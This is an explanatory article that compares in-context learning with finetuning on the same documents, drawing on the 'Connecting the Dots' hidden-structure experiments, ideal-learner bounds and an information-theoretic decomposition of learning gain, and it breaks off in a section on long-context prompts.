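# In-context learning and finetuning on the same documents

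## What does it mean to learn the same documents in context or by finetuning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these during pretraining, a long first round of training on a very large body of text. Someone who wants the model to use documents that were not in that text has two main options. In-context learning puts the documents in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Finetuning trains the model further on the documents, which changes the weights.

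Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare in-context learning to an open-book exam and finetuning to a closed-book one. The analogy slightly overstates the advantage of in-context learning, because a student can leaf back and forth through the book, while a model that has to answer immediately gets a single pass through its network.

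A small example shows what happens on each route. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave real cities code names and wrote short documents about where they lie. Three of the documents, slightly reworded, come to this:

- City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.
- City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago.
- City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

City 50337 is Paris. None of the documents reveals this, but someone with a globe could use them to work out roughly where it is. The first distance puts the city on a ring around Sydney, and the second on a ring around Santiago. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounded it, so the rings are broad bands that overlap across a long stretch of western Europe and the nearby sea. The Kinshasa document barely narrows this down, so it takes more distances to distinguish Paris from its neighbours.

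The city's identity is a hidden structure, meaning a fact or rule that the documents together imply but no single document states. Research papers usually call such a structure a latent.

### Reading the documents in context

For in-context learning, the prompt contains the three documents followed by a question, such as "What is City 50337?" Each example in a prompt is called a shot, so this is a three-shot prompt. The model's weights don't change.

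Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, which makes the Sydney document roughly ten tokens long. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of one million tokens, enough for nearly 100,000 documents of that length.

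The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a fixed stack of layers then revises. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token up to that point, and gives each of those tokens a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in *q*. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example "she sat by the river bank", where attention to "river" pushes the vector for "bank" towards water and away from money.

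In the city prompt, attention can carry "Sydney" and "16,900" forward to the end of the question. To produce "Paris", the model also has to combine the distances with whatever geography its weights already hold, and it has a limited number of layers in which to do this. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. One such run from input to next token is called a forward pass.

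In language models, each token can usually attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the documents come first, the network therefore processes them the same way whatever question follows. The question can affect only how its own tokens and those of any answer attend to the documents.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, can take more steps than one forward pass allows. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers immediately has to find both the year and the winner within its forward pass, but one that first writes "1989" can read the year from its context and then only has to find the winner.

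A model can use chain of thought whether it learned the documents in context or by finetuning. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that chain of thought helped finetuned models combine facts they had seen only in training. Treutlein and colleagues did not let their in-context models reason in writing about the documents, so any failures show only that those models could not answer directly.

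### Training on the documents

Finetuning uses each of the same three documents as a separate training example. In the city experiment, the model receives a document up to "the distance between City 50337 and Sydney is" and has to predict the rest.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a single token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 if that probability is 0.1 and 0.69 if it is 0.5. Training averages the loss over the included tokens and over a batch of documents. Treutlein and colleagues used batches of 32 and included only the tokens in the answer, so their models were not trained to predict the wording of the question.

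Next, the training program works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. These numbers together form the gradient. A gradient step moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. An epoch is one pass through the training documents. The city models were trained for one epoch, while Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs for fifty and compared the methods at the best point.

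After finetuning, the documents are no longer available to the model. The prompt contains only the question "What is City 50337?" and any general instructions. If the model answers "Paris", it is using something that finetuning stored in its weights.

It is a little odd that this can work, because the Sydney document and the Santiago document never appear in the same context, and no training example asks for the city's name. The documents are connected only through their effects on the weights. A plausible explanation is that treating "City 50337" like Paris improves the prediction of every distance at once, whereas storing the Sydney figure helps with only one. Evans makes a related suggestion, that some of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. This ability is called inductive out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring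 a hidden structure from many training documents and using it later with none of them in the context.

Full finetuning trains all of a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses fewer computing resources by freezing an existing weight matrix *W* and training a small addition to it. The model then uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Full finetuning and LoRA can give different results on the same documents.

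### The two predictions side by side

Written as probabilities, the two routes look like this:

**In context:** *p*(answer | documents, question; old weights)

**By finetuning:** *p*(answer | question; new weights)

The vertical bar means "given". The documents appear to the right of it in the first line but not in the second, where they have an effect only through the change from the old weights to the new ones.

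Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, set up the comparison in this way and treat both routes as forms of memory. In a language model, the memory for in-context learning is the key-value cache, the collection of keys and values that attention computed from the documents. For finetuning it is the weights. They score either memory by how far it raises the probability of the correct answer above what the untouched model gave it:

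gain = log₂(probability after learning / probability before)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/32 before learning from the documents and one of the methods raises it to 1/2, the gain is four bits. A negative gain means the documents made the prediction worse, which can happen with either method.

### Where the computation goes

Finetuning does its heavy computation before the model is asked any questions. In every epoch, each document goes through a forward pass and then a backward pass to compute the gradient. Answering a question afterwards requires computation only for the tokens in the question and answer. In-context learning needs no training, but the documents have to be available to the model at every query. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same data and did not try to equalise the computation, because it happens at such different stages.

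Putting documents in context can cost much less when many questions concern the same documents. If the beginning of the prompt doesn't change, neither do its keys and values, so a provider can cache them instead of recomputing them for each request. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache this text on its recent models and, on most of them, 0.1 times the normal price to reuse it. At those rates, including the same documents in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing them once at the normal price, instead of ten times as much. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million tokens read from the cache cost $0.20, so a collection of 500,000 tokens costs $4 to process at the normal price and $0.10 to read from the cache.

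Prices are only a rough guide to computation, and stored results expire. OpenAI guarantees them for 30 minutes by default. Each new token must also still attend to the stored ones. Caching saves computation but doesn't change what the model has learned, so if the model misses a hidden structure on a fresh reading, it will also miss it on a cached one.

Some methods fall between in-context learning and finetuning. They read a context at question time and encode it in temporary changes to the weights, which avoids the growing amount of compute that long prompts need. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new information mixes with the general knowledge already in the weights, so the model may fail to treat it as context. To address this, the paper attaches an identifier to each encoded context, uses it to make the model recite the text, and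 then prompts the model to work from what it has recited.

### Three kinds of test

Whether a model has "learned the documents" depends on what you ask it afterwards. Three kinds of question come up often in this research, and a model can answer one kind correctly and fail at another.

The test closest to the documents uses a new example of the kind the model was trained on, such as the distance from City 50337 to Melbourne, if Melbourne was not in the training set. A good answer is some evidence of learning, but a model can get fairly close without working out that City 50337 is Paris. Melbourne is about 700 km from Sydney, so their distances from Paris can differ by no more than that, and a model that repeated the Sydney figure would seem fairly accurate.

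Other questions require the model to rearrange or combine facts stated in the documents. For example, the model can answer "Is City 50337 closer to Sydney or to Santiago?" by comparing distances from two documents, without identifying the city. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of this kind, built from invented words so that pretraining could not supply the answers. In one type, the reversal, the model should conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. In another, the syllogism, it should conclude from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

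The answer to a question about the hidden structure does not appear in any of the documents. The direct question is "What is City 50337?" Treutlein and colleagues also asked which country the city is in and what people commonly eat there. The food question requires an additional step, from the city to its country and then to the cuisine. Knowledge of the cuisine has to come from pretraining, since the documents contain only distances and directions.

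### The puzzle

Researchers have not settled whether a model learns more from the same documents in context or by finetuning. Treutlein and colleagues found that finetuning did better on all five of their hidden-structure tasks, and that GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline with the city documents in context. They added that they were not predicting the same result for learning in general. Lampinen and colleagues used the same data for both methods and found that in-context learning generalised better overall on questions that rearrange or combine stated facts.

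More recent results are still mixed. In *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), the average score on five sets of questions about documents was 73.6 with the document in context, 64.5 after LoRA and 59.8 after full finetuning, compared with 24.9 without the document. Ghosh and colleagues taught models artificial languages and found that finetuning was better in most of them at recognising new strings from the same language. The two methods were about equal on altered versions of the language.

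The results probably differ partly because the studies used different kinds of questions. Their set-ups also differed. Ghosh and colleagues call the earlier comparisons "mixed and inconclusive". They fault some studies that favoured finetuning for using models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, and some that favoured in-context learning for using as little as one epoch of finetuning. But finetuning did better in the city experiment, which also used one epoch, so short training cannot fully explain which method does better.

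## What happened when hidden-structure documents were put in the context window?

The city experiment in *Connecting the Dots* grew out of a safety concern. Even if a developer deleted every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from a model's training data, the model might infer the fact from hints scattered across other documents. To test whether models can do this, the researchers built five harmless tasks and finetuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on each.

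Each task consisted of a hidden structure, generated documents that depend on it, and questions that a model can answer reliably only if it has worked out the structure.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether finetuned models could infer the hidden structure at all. As a side experiment, they gave GPT-3.5, without finetuning, some of the same documents in its context window and asked it the same questions. The finetuned models did better on average in all five tasks, and in three of the tasks having the documents in context essentially didn't help.

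### Why the scores need baselines

The score is usually the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For answers longer than one token, the researchers sampled several responses and counted how many were right.

A model can do quite well on this measure without having learned anything. Paris is so well known that a model might answer "Paris" fairly often whatever code name it sees. The model's score before finetuning is a poor baseline, because a model that has never seen City 50337 will usually refuse to answer. It then scores close to zero, so almost any finetuned model looks impressive by comparison.

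For most questions the researchers used a harder baseline, keeping the target answer the same but changing the name in the question. Suppose a finetuned model answers "Paris" half the time when asked about City 50337. If it also answers "Paris" half the time for the codes that stand for Tokyo and Lagos, it has only learned to say "Paris" more often. In the task with 19 hidden functions, a model that always gave one of the 19 definitions without having learned which name went with which would score about 5%.

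Multiple-choice questions about the cities rarely led to refusals, so the baseline for them is the model before finetuning. When the researchers used the correct country's nearest neighbours as the wrong options, the question was too easy even for a model without finetuning, because models tend to pick the geographically central country. For Paris, they instead listed the countries around Belgium, which include France but don't centre on it.

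### What finetuning achieved

The Locations task had five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers compared each of them with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't identify a hidden city from a nearby one. They asked for distances and directions, in five phrasings each, and added a few comparisons between the hidden cities. This made 5,045 documents per hidden city, or 25,225 in total. They finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different code names.

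For known cities that were not in the training documents, the finetuned models' distance estimates were typically off by 283 km, which is less than the distance from Paris to London. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They gave 57% probability to the right dish when the four other options came from neighbouring countries.

The researchers chose large, popular cities to avoid a problem with finetuned GPT-3.5, which would answer Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even if the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. So 56% is probably a good deal higher than the figure for cities picked at random.

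In the Coins task, each document is a short Python program that depends on one coin flip. One version contains the line `print(KLS.flip())`, and the model has to predict the output, H or T. KLS is one of four coins. In every run, two were fair, one was biased towards heads, and one was equally biased towards tails, with the favoured side landing either 70% or 80% of the time. The models went through 6,000 documents four times. Only 120 of those documents are distinct, so the bias shows up only in how often each one appears. If KLS lands heads 80% of the time, the program above ends in H four times as often as in T.

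One test question asks the model whether to stake 25 or 75 on heads. Finetuned GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions about which way a coin was biased, but it failed to tell biased coins from fair ones and was poor at giving the exact bias. When the options were 0.7 and 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, even when the true bias was 0.7. Models trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to identify the true bias for 22 of the 24 models. The information was therefore in the weights, but it only slightly affected the answers. The models also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of more than 90% after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, and the researchers don't know why.

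The Functions task uses functions with meaningless names. For example, a program prints the value of `kwoats(-75)`, and the model has to predict −19. The hidden structure is what each function does, and `kwoats` divides by four and rounds down. There were 19 functions, most of them simple arithmetic, and 96,000 documents. About half the documents were plain examples of an input and its output. The rest combined functions or added numbers to their outputs, but used only eight of the functions.

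The conference version of *Connecting the Dots* gives the finetuned scores:

- Writing a correct definition in Python: 43%, against a baseline of 3%.
- Choosing the right description from a list: 74%, against 20%.
- Finding an input that would produce a given output: 60%, against 11%.

The score for finding inputs is a little surprising, because the training documents only went from input to output. The researchers suggest that the models could use what they had already learned about inverting functions.

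These averages hide large differences between functions. The models could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate experiment with larger numbers, they did well on x + 883. The researchers list several possible reasons, including noise, but don't settle on one.

A code name may make a task easier, because it gives the model something to attach its knowledge to. Mixture of Functions has no code names. For each model, the researchers picked two functions from a list of five, such as x − 1 and 3x. Each document showed three examples of one of the two functions, such as 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, and −19 gives −20 for x − 1. Nothing in the 6,000 documents indicated how many functions there were.

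Afterwards the model saw all five functions and had to select every one that could have produced the examples. Only the exact pair counted as correct, so picking a pair at random would succeed one time in ten. The finetuned models beat their baseline, but the researchers describe the performance as poor in absolute terms. Yet the same models predicted the training examples almost perfectly, so a model can evidently predict the documents without being able to describe the rule behind them.

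In Parity Learning, the hidden structure is the values of eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document shows only whether the sum of four to six variables, sometimes with repeats, is odd or even. In one document, for example, RDLLW + UHYCS + WQQKG + ZAQMU is odd. One or three of those variables must equal 1, but the document doesn't show which ones, so the model needs to combine it with many others to find any single value.

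After finetuning on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of about 80% on questions such as "What is the value of WQQKG?", where guessing would give 50%. Meta's Llama 3 also beat its baseline on this task, after training on twelve times as many examples.

The researchers also finetuned GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. On all four tasks, it answered questions about the hidden structure better than GPT-3.5 did, though on three of them it was no better at predicting new documents like those it was trained on.

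### What the model did with the documents in context

For the in-context test, the researchers put 10, 100 or 200 documents before each question. They couldn't use more because of the size of GPT-3.5's context window. The model had to answer without chain of thought.

For almost all questions about City 50337, they used only documents that compared it with the most populous of the known cities, to make the documents as informative as possible. Questions about a function came with examples of that function. For Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, they sampled documents at random from the training set. The main Locations and Parity Learning charts use the best result from the three document counts, which slightly favours in-context learning.

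| Task | Relevant documents in finetuning | In-context score compared with its baseline | Effect of going from 10 to 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 5,045 per city | No better | Little or none |
| Coins | 1,500 per coin | Essentially no better | Little or none |
| Functions | About 5,000 per question | Better on every kind of question | Roughly none |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | Better on most kinds of question | Worse |
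| Parity Learning | 32,000 | Worse on almost every kind of question | Little or none |

Parity Learning shows why the baselines matter. With documents in context, GPT-3.5 scored close to 60% overall, but its baseline was higher on almost every kind of question, so there is no sign that it had learned the values. It often answered in the right format but couldn't tell which variables were 1 and which were 0. Even with 200 documents in context, it couldn't do the original task of predicting whether a new sum was odd or even, so the problem wasn't just that it had found the values and couldn't state them.

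The model did learn something from the documents in the two function tasks. In Functions, going from 10 to 100 documents slightly improved its predictions of new outputs, but adding another 100 didn't improve them further. Its performance on questions about the functions themselves stayed roughly the same.

In-context learning did better than finetuning on some of the Functions questions, including composition, where the model has to apply one hidden function to the output of another. Composition was one of the finetuned models' weakest areas, and they beat their baseline only modestly, even though their training included compositions of other functions and the documents in context contained none. This exception isn't visible in the overall average, which the researchers call a crude measure.

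In Mixture of Functions, scores fell as the number of documents rose, and the researchers offer no explanation. From the overall results, they concluded that the small number of documents was probably not what limited in-context learning. They also thought it unlikely that finetuned models were recalling memorised documents and working out the answer when asked, since the model could not work it out even with documents in its context window.

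### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers acknowledge that the test favoured finetuning. They chose the tasks to demonstrate what finetuning could do and made no particular effort to improve the in-context results. For finetuning, they picked the training settings after preliminary runs, used Python programs in most tasks because this worked better, and tried many wordings of one of the Coins questions before choosing one.

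The prompts for in-context learning were mostly finetuning documents followed by a question. In Locations, the standard instructions told the model that it worked for a GPS company and had access to a database of code names and real names. These instructions make sense for a finetuned model, which has to answer from what it has learned, but they seem less suitable for a model that has to work out a location from a list of distances. A prompt that explained the problem might have worked better. The researchers suggest trying chain of thought in future work.

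The two methods didn't always use the same model either. For both function tasks, the researchers finetuned an older version of GPT-3.5 whose context window was too small for 200 examples, so they ran the in-context test on a newer one. This probably matters less than the prompts, but it means the comparison isn't exact.

A stronger model might have changed the results more. In unpublished preliminary runs, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 improved in-context performance across the board. The researchers also published a small test of GPT-4o on the Locations task, leaving out the multiple-choice questions to save money. GPT-4o did better in context than GPT-3.5 but worse than a finetuned version of GPT-4, an older model, so the comparison with finetuning involves two different models. Still, the test suggests that some of the failure was specific to GPT-3.5.

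Finetuning was unreliable as well. The researchers said its results could vary a lot and depend on the wording of the prompt, especially with more complicated structures such as those in Mixture of Functions. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a structure through finetuning that the same kind of model misses in context, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers picked the tasks with finetuning in mind.

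### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a rerun of the in-context tests on models from 2025 or 2026. A March 2026 reading list by Evans includes three later papers on this kind of inference. Two study other hidden structures, such as a preference for risk in a model's training examples. The third reuses two of the original tasks, but only for finetuning.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used LoRA to finetune Google's Gemma 3 12B on Locations and Functions. The result depended heavily on which layers they trained. With LoRA on every layer, the model got almost none of the hidden-structure questions right. Training a single layer worked well for the function 3x + 2, as long as the layer was not too late in the network. It worked to some extent when the hidden city was Tokyo, but only in a narrow band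 of layers. They think single-layer training probably helps by preventing overfitting, where a model fits its training documents so closely that it generalises badly.

The original finetuning scores therefore may not hold for other models and training methods. If someone had compared in-context learning with all-layer LoRA on Gemma, they might have found no advantage for finetuning.

The same paper helps explain how finetuning can succeed. Wang and colleagues found that each single-layer LoRA mostly added a vector along a single line, whatever text the model was reading. They then left the weights unchanged and trained only a vector, which they added wherever the code name appeared. This also let the model answer questions about the hidden structure. They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses for many kinds of questions about the city, and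 that training finds a vector that steers the code name towards that representation.

On this account, finetuning on thousands of distances doesn't have to teach the model any geography. It only has to link a code name to something the model already knows. The vectors that training found pointed in very different directions from the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name. Separate training runs on the same function also produced vectors that were not very similar to each other.

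Wang and colleagues did not test how Gemma would do with the documents in context. The in-context half of the Locations task should now be easy to repeat, since all 5,045 documents about a city would fit comfortably in a window of a million tokens. Researchers could run the test both with and without chain of thought.

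## Did the model have enough documents in context to find the answer?

GPT-3.5 missed most of the hidden structures even with up to 200 documents in its context window. Either the documents didn't contain enough evidence, or the model failed to use it. One way to tell which is to work out how many documents an ideal learner would need. An ideal learner draws every conclusion the documents support, however much calculation this takes. For almost every question, it would need fewer than 200 documents.

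### What an ideal learner would need

The most demanding question was whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. If both are equally likely beforehand, the ideal learner chooses the bias that makes the observed flips more probable, which is 80% if more than about 75% of them were heads.

Luck can push the share of heads to the wrong side of that line. Over *n* flips, the share has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.458/√*n* for the 0.7 coin and 0.4/√*n* for the 0.8 coin. To be wrong only 10% of the time, the learner needs the line to be 1.28 standard deviations from both true values. The gap of 0.1 between them has to cover both distances:

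1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)/√*n* = 0.1

This gives *n* ≈ 121. An exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122 flips, or 200 for an error rate of 5%.

Most of the other coin questions were much easier. If the learner knows that a coin favours one side 70% of the time, nine flips are enough to tell which side with 90% reliability.

An ideal learner can treat the documents in Parity Learning as equations. Take three variables, each 0 or 1, and three documents:

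- *x* + *y* + *z* is even.
- *x* + *y* is odd.
- *y* + *z* is odd.

Adding the first two sums gives 2*x* + 2*y* + *z*, which must be odd. Since 2*x* and 2*y* are even, *z* = 1. The third document then gives *y* = 0, and the second gives *x* = 1. This is Gaussian elimination modulo 2, which *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes as the standard way to learn parity functions.

A document helps only if it adds something new. If the first one had said that *x* + *z* is even, it would have been useless, because this already follows from the other two. Finding eight variables takes eight independent equations, and some random documents are redundant. With the experiment's mix of four, five and six terms, twelve random documents determine all eight values about 90% of the time, and twenty do so more than 99% of the time. At least one document must have five terms, because swapping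 every 0 and 1 never changes whether a sum of four or six terms is odd. Without a five-term document, the right answer and the answer with every value swapped would both fit.

Mixture of Functions needs even fewer documents. Each document shows three input-output pairs from one of two equally likely functions, so the probability that ten documents include both functions is 1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.8%. The functions are easy to identify from the five candidates listed in the question, since only six of the 198 possible inputs give the same output under two candidates. If the number of functions weren't known, the answer would be a little less certain, because ten documents would miss at least one of three functions about 5% of the time.

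Exact distances to two known cities usually leave two possible points on the globe for a hidden city, and a third distance determines which is correct, unless the three known cities lie on the same great circle. In the real documents, the random error and rounding together have a standard deviation of about 120 km. Each distance constrains the hidden city's position only along the line towards the known city, so with *n* distances in evenly spread directions, the typical error in position is about 2 × 120/√*n* km. With a hundred distances, the error would be about 24 km, easily small enough to tell Paris from London.

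With the same numbers of documents as GPT-3.5, an ideal learner would have done roughly this well, assuming that half of the city documents gave distances and the rest gave directions, which add little:

| Question | 10 documents | 100 documents | 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the coin's bias 0.7 or 0.8? | 65% right | 88% right | 95% right |
| Which side does a 70% coin favour? | 90% right | Almost always right | Almost always right |
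| What are all eight parity values? | Settled about two-thirds of the time | Almost always settled | Almost always settled |
| Which two functions are in the mixture? | Both seen 99.8% of the time | Almost always both seen | Almost always both seen |
| Where is the hidden city? | Within about 110 km | Within about 35 km | Within about 25 km |

These figures make the task look easier than it was for GPT-3.5. The ideal learner has a perfect map, knows which biases and functions are possible, and can easily read coin flips out of 15 different kinds of program. The coin figures treat the flips as independent, but the training set had fixed proportions of heads and tails, so a sample from it is slightly more informative. Even so, GPT-3.5 failed at Parity Learning with about ten times the evidence the ideal learner needs.

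### Information is not the same as computation

The largest idealisation is that computing power is unlimited. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that standard information theory makes the same assumption. One of its examples is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short secret key into a long string of digits. The key fully determines the digits, so an observer with unlimited computing power could exploit the pattern. But a good generator's output looks random to any realistic observer without the key.

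Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that depends on the observer. Usable information is how much some data improve the best prediction that a chosen class of predictors can make. Suppose *x* and *y* are random bits and the task is to predict whether their sum is odd. Together they determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it. But a predictor that can only add up a weighted score for each bit does no better than guessing, so the usable information for that class is zero. If someone computes the product *xy* and supplies it as well, the same kind of predictor can get every answer right from *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, even though the product adds no new evidence. As Xu and colleagues note, computation can create usable information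 but never information in the standard sense.

Learning methods differ in the same way. Gaussian elimination solves parity problems quickly from about as many examples as there are variables. Other methods use only approximate averages over many examples, known as statistical queries. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) places a noisy form of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, in this group and lists Gaussian elimination as one of the few methods outside it.

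Having enough documents to determine the answer doesn't guarantee that a particular method can learn it from them. If *k* of *n* variables equal 1, the work needed to find them with statistical queries grows at least as fast as *n*ᵏ, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). For five variables out of a hundred, *n*ᵏ is ten billion, although about a hundred examples would contain the answer. The experiment had only four out of eight, which makes *n*ᵏ about 4,000, so this theory gives no reason to expect failure on such a small problem.

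Elimination also breaks down when some of the labels are wrong, because adding equations combines their errors (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*). The parity documents had no wrong labels.

### Putting the failure in bits

Chlon and Huang give a formula that separates what a memory contains, whether in context or in the weights, from what the model does with it. It splits the average gain from learning, measured in bits as before, into three terms:

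**gain = bits stored + prior correction − decoding loss**

Suppose the hidden city is equally likely to be any of eight cities. Before learning, the model assigns a probability of 1/16 to each of the eight and the remaining 1/2 to refusals and other cities. With the documents in context, it assigns a probability of 1/4 to the correct city.

*Bits stored* is how much information the memory holds about the answer. If the documents identify the city, this is three bits, since three yes-or-no questions can pick out one of eight cities.

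*Prior correction* is the benefit of correcting the model's initial expectations. Dropping the wasted half of the probability would double each city's share from 1/16 to 1/8, a gain of one bit. Documents that contain nothing about this city can still provide this correction, for example by showing what kind of answer to give. Chlon and Huang use this to explain why examples with random labels can still improve a model's answers.

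*Decoding loss* is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best prediction possible from the same memory. Here the best prediction would give the correct city a probability of 1, so the model loses 2 bits by giving it only 1/4. The gain is therefore 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 bits, which matches the rise in probability from 1/16 to 1/4.

The proof is short. Call the answer *Q* and the memory *Z*. Let *p*₀ be the model's probabilities before learning, *p* its probabilities afterwards, and *P* the true probabilities across all the cases the test could have drawn. Then:

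log₂ [*p*(*Q*|*Z*) / *p*₀(*Q*)] = log₂ [*P*(*Q*|*Z*) / *P*(*Q*)] + log₂ [*P*(*Q*) / *p*₀(*Q*)] − log₂ [*P*(*Q*|*Z*) / *p*(*Q*|*Z*)]

The *P* terms on the right cancel, so the two sides are equal. Averaging over the cases turns the three terms on the right into the bits stored, the prior correction and the decoding loss. The last two are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and can't be negative.

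Now compare finetuning with in-context learning on the same documents and questions. The prior correction is the same for both, so it drops out:

finetuning's lead = (bits stored by finetuning − bits stored in context) + (decoding loss in context − decoding loss after finetuning)

If the documents fit in the context window, the key-value cache keeps all their information about the answer. Finetuning computes the new weights from the same documents, so the weights can't store more of that information than the cache does, and the first bracket is zero or negative. The decoding loss after finetuning can't be negative. Finetuning's advantage is therefore at most the decoding loss in context, which is two bits in the city example.

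The bound also works in reverse. If finetuning leads by half a bit, the model with the documents in context must be wasting at least half a bit. Chlon and Huang found a lead of about this size, 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it four short passages of Shakespeare, either in context or as finetuning data, and measured how well it predicted other passages. The four passages contained information about the general kind of text, but not about the particular passages in the test. With the passages in context, GPT-2 had failed to adjust its predictions to Shakespeare, so a decoding loss doesn't by itself prove that a model missed a hidden structure.

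Chlon and Huang also trained a tiny transformer to learn numerical relationships from examples in context. When all the examples fit in its context window, they estimated the decoding loss at only 0.27 to 0.43 bits, which left very little for finetuning to improve. Every finetuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse.

### Applying the bound to the 2024 experiment

The scores in *Connecting the Dots* don't directly measure the decoding loss, because finetuning used far more documents than the context held. Finetuning's lead over in-context learning can therefore be as large as the decoding loss in context plus the gain from any information about the answer in the extra documents.

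The ideal-learner calculations limit how much information the extra documents can add. They add almost none about the parity values, because 200 documents are already enough to determine them. For the choice between 0.7 and 0.8, the ideal learner has an error rate of 5% after 200 flips. That leaves at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so further flips can add at most 0.29 bits of information.

Another problem is that the researchers reported average probabilities, while the formula needs average log probabilities. An average of 80% could mean that the model gave the right answer a probability of 80% every time, or that it gave it 100% in four cases out of five and almost 0% in the fifth. The model would lose many more bits in the second case.

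For in-context parity, though, the average probability is enough to put a minimum on the decoding loss, because the average of −log₂ *p* is never smaller than −log₂ of the average *p*. GPT-3.5's average probability was close to 60% on questions with two possible answers, so with documents that settle the answer, its decoding loss was at least about 0.7 bits per question. Knowing the answer is worth only one bit, which means the model left most of the evidence in its context unused. This estimate doesn't depend on the finetuning results.

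### What sample efficiency can mean

Sample efficiency usually means how few documents a learner needs to reach a given performance. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured it by dividing the number of examples in-context learning needed by the number an ideal learner needed. They used small transformers trained to predict noisy mathematical functions from examples. The ratio was close to 1 when the required accuracy was low but often reached about 1.5 when it was high. At that ratio, the question about the two coin biases would take 183 flips instead of 122, still within the 200 supplied.

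The number of times a model goes through the documents matters as well as the number of documents. In another of Chlon and Huang's tests, GPT-2 had to continue extracts from a 512-token passage. With the passage in context, it needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token (lower is better). With finetuning instead, it needed 5.44 to 6.64 bits after one epoch, 2.91 to 4.46 after four, and 0.23 to 0.36 after sixteen. Finetuning therefore overtook in-context learning without any new text. Repetition can also occur within a single epoch. For example, the Mixture of Functions models were trained on each input-output pair about 45 times for each function.

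Efficiency can also refer to the amount of computation used. About twenty parity documents contain all the evidence about the eight values, so nearly all of the 32,000 used in finetuning added no new evidence. The extra documents provided more gradient steps, and so more computation, than one pass over twenty documents would. We don't know whether finetuning needed that many, because the researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work.

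## Does adding more documents to the context keep helping?

In the 2024 hidden-structure tests, GPT-3.5's scores mostly stayed flat as the number of documents rose from 10 to 200. On many other tasks, accuracy keeps rising as hundreds or even thousands of examples are added. This seems to depend mainly on whether the model can answer by finding a few useful examples or has to combine evidence from all of them.

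### Learning from thousands of labelled examples

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024; final version at NAACL 2025) reports experiments with up to 3,000 examples in a single prompt.

In five of their six datasets, the models have to assign a short text to a category. One of these, Banking-77, consists of messages from bank customers, such as "My physical card is not working", which belongs to the category "card not working". The researchers chose the examples at random, averaged the results over ten random orders, and allowed the models to answer only with valid categories.

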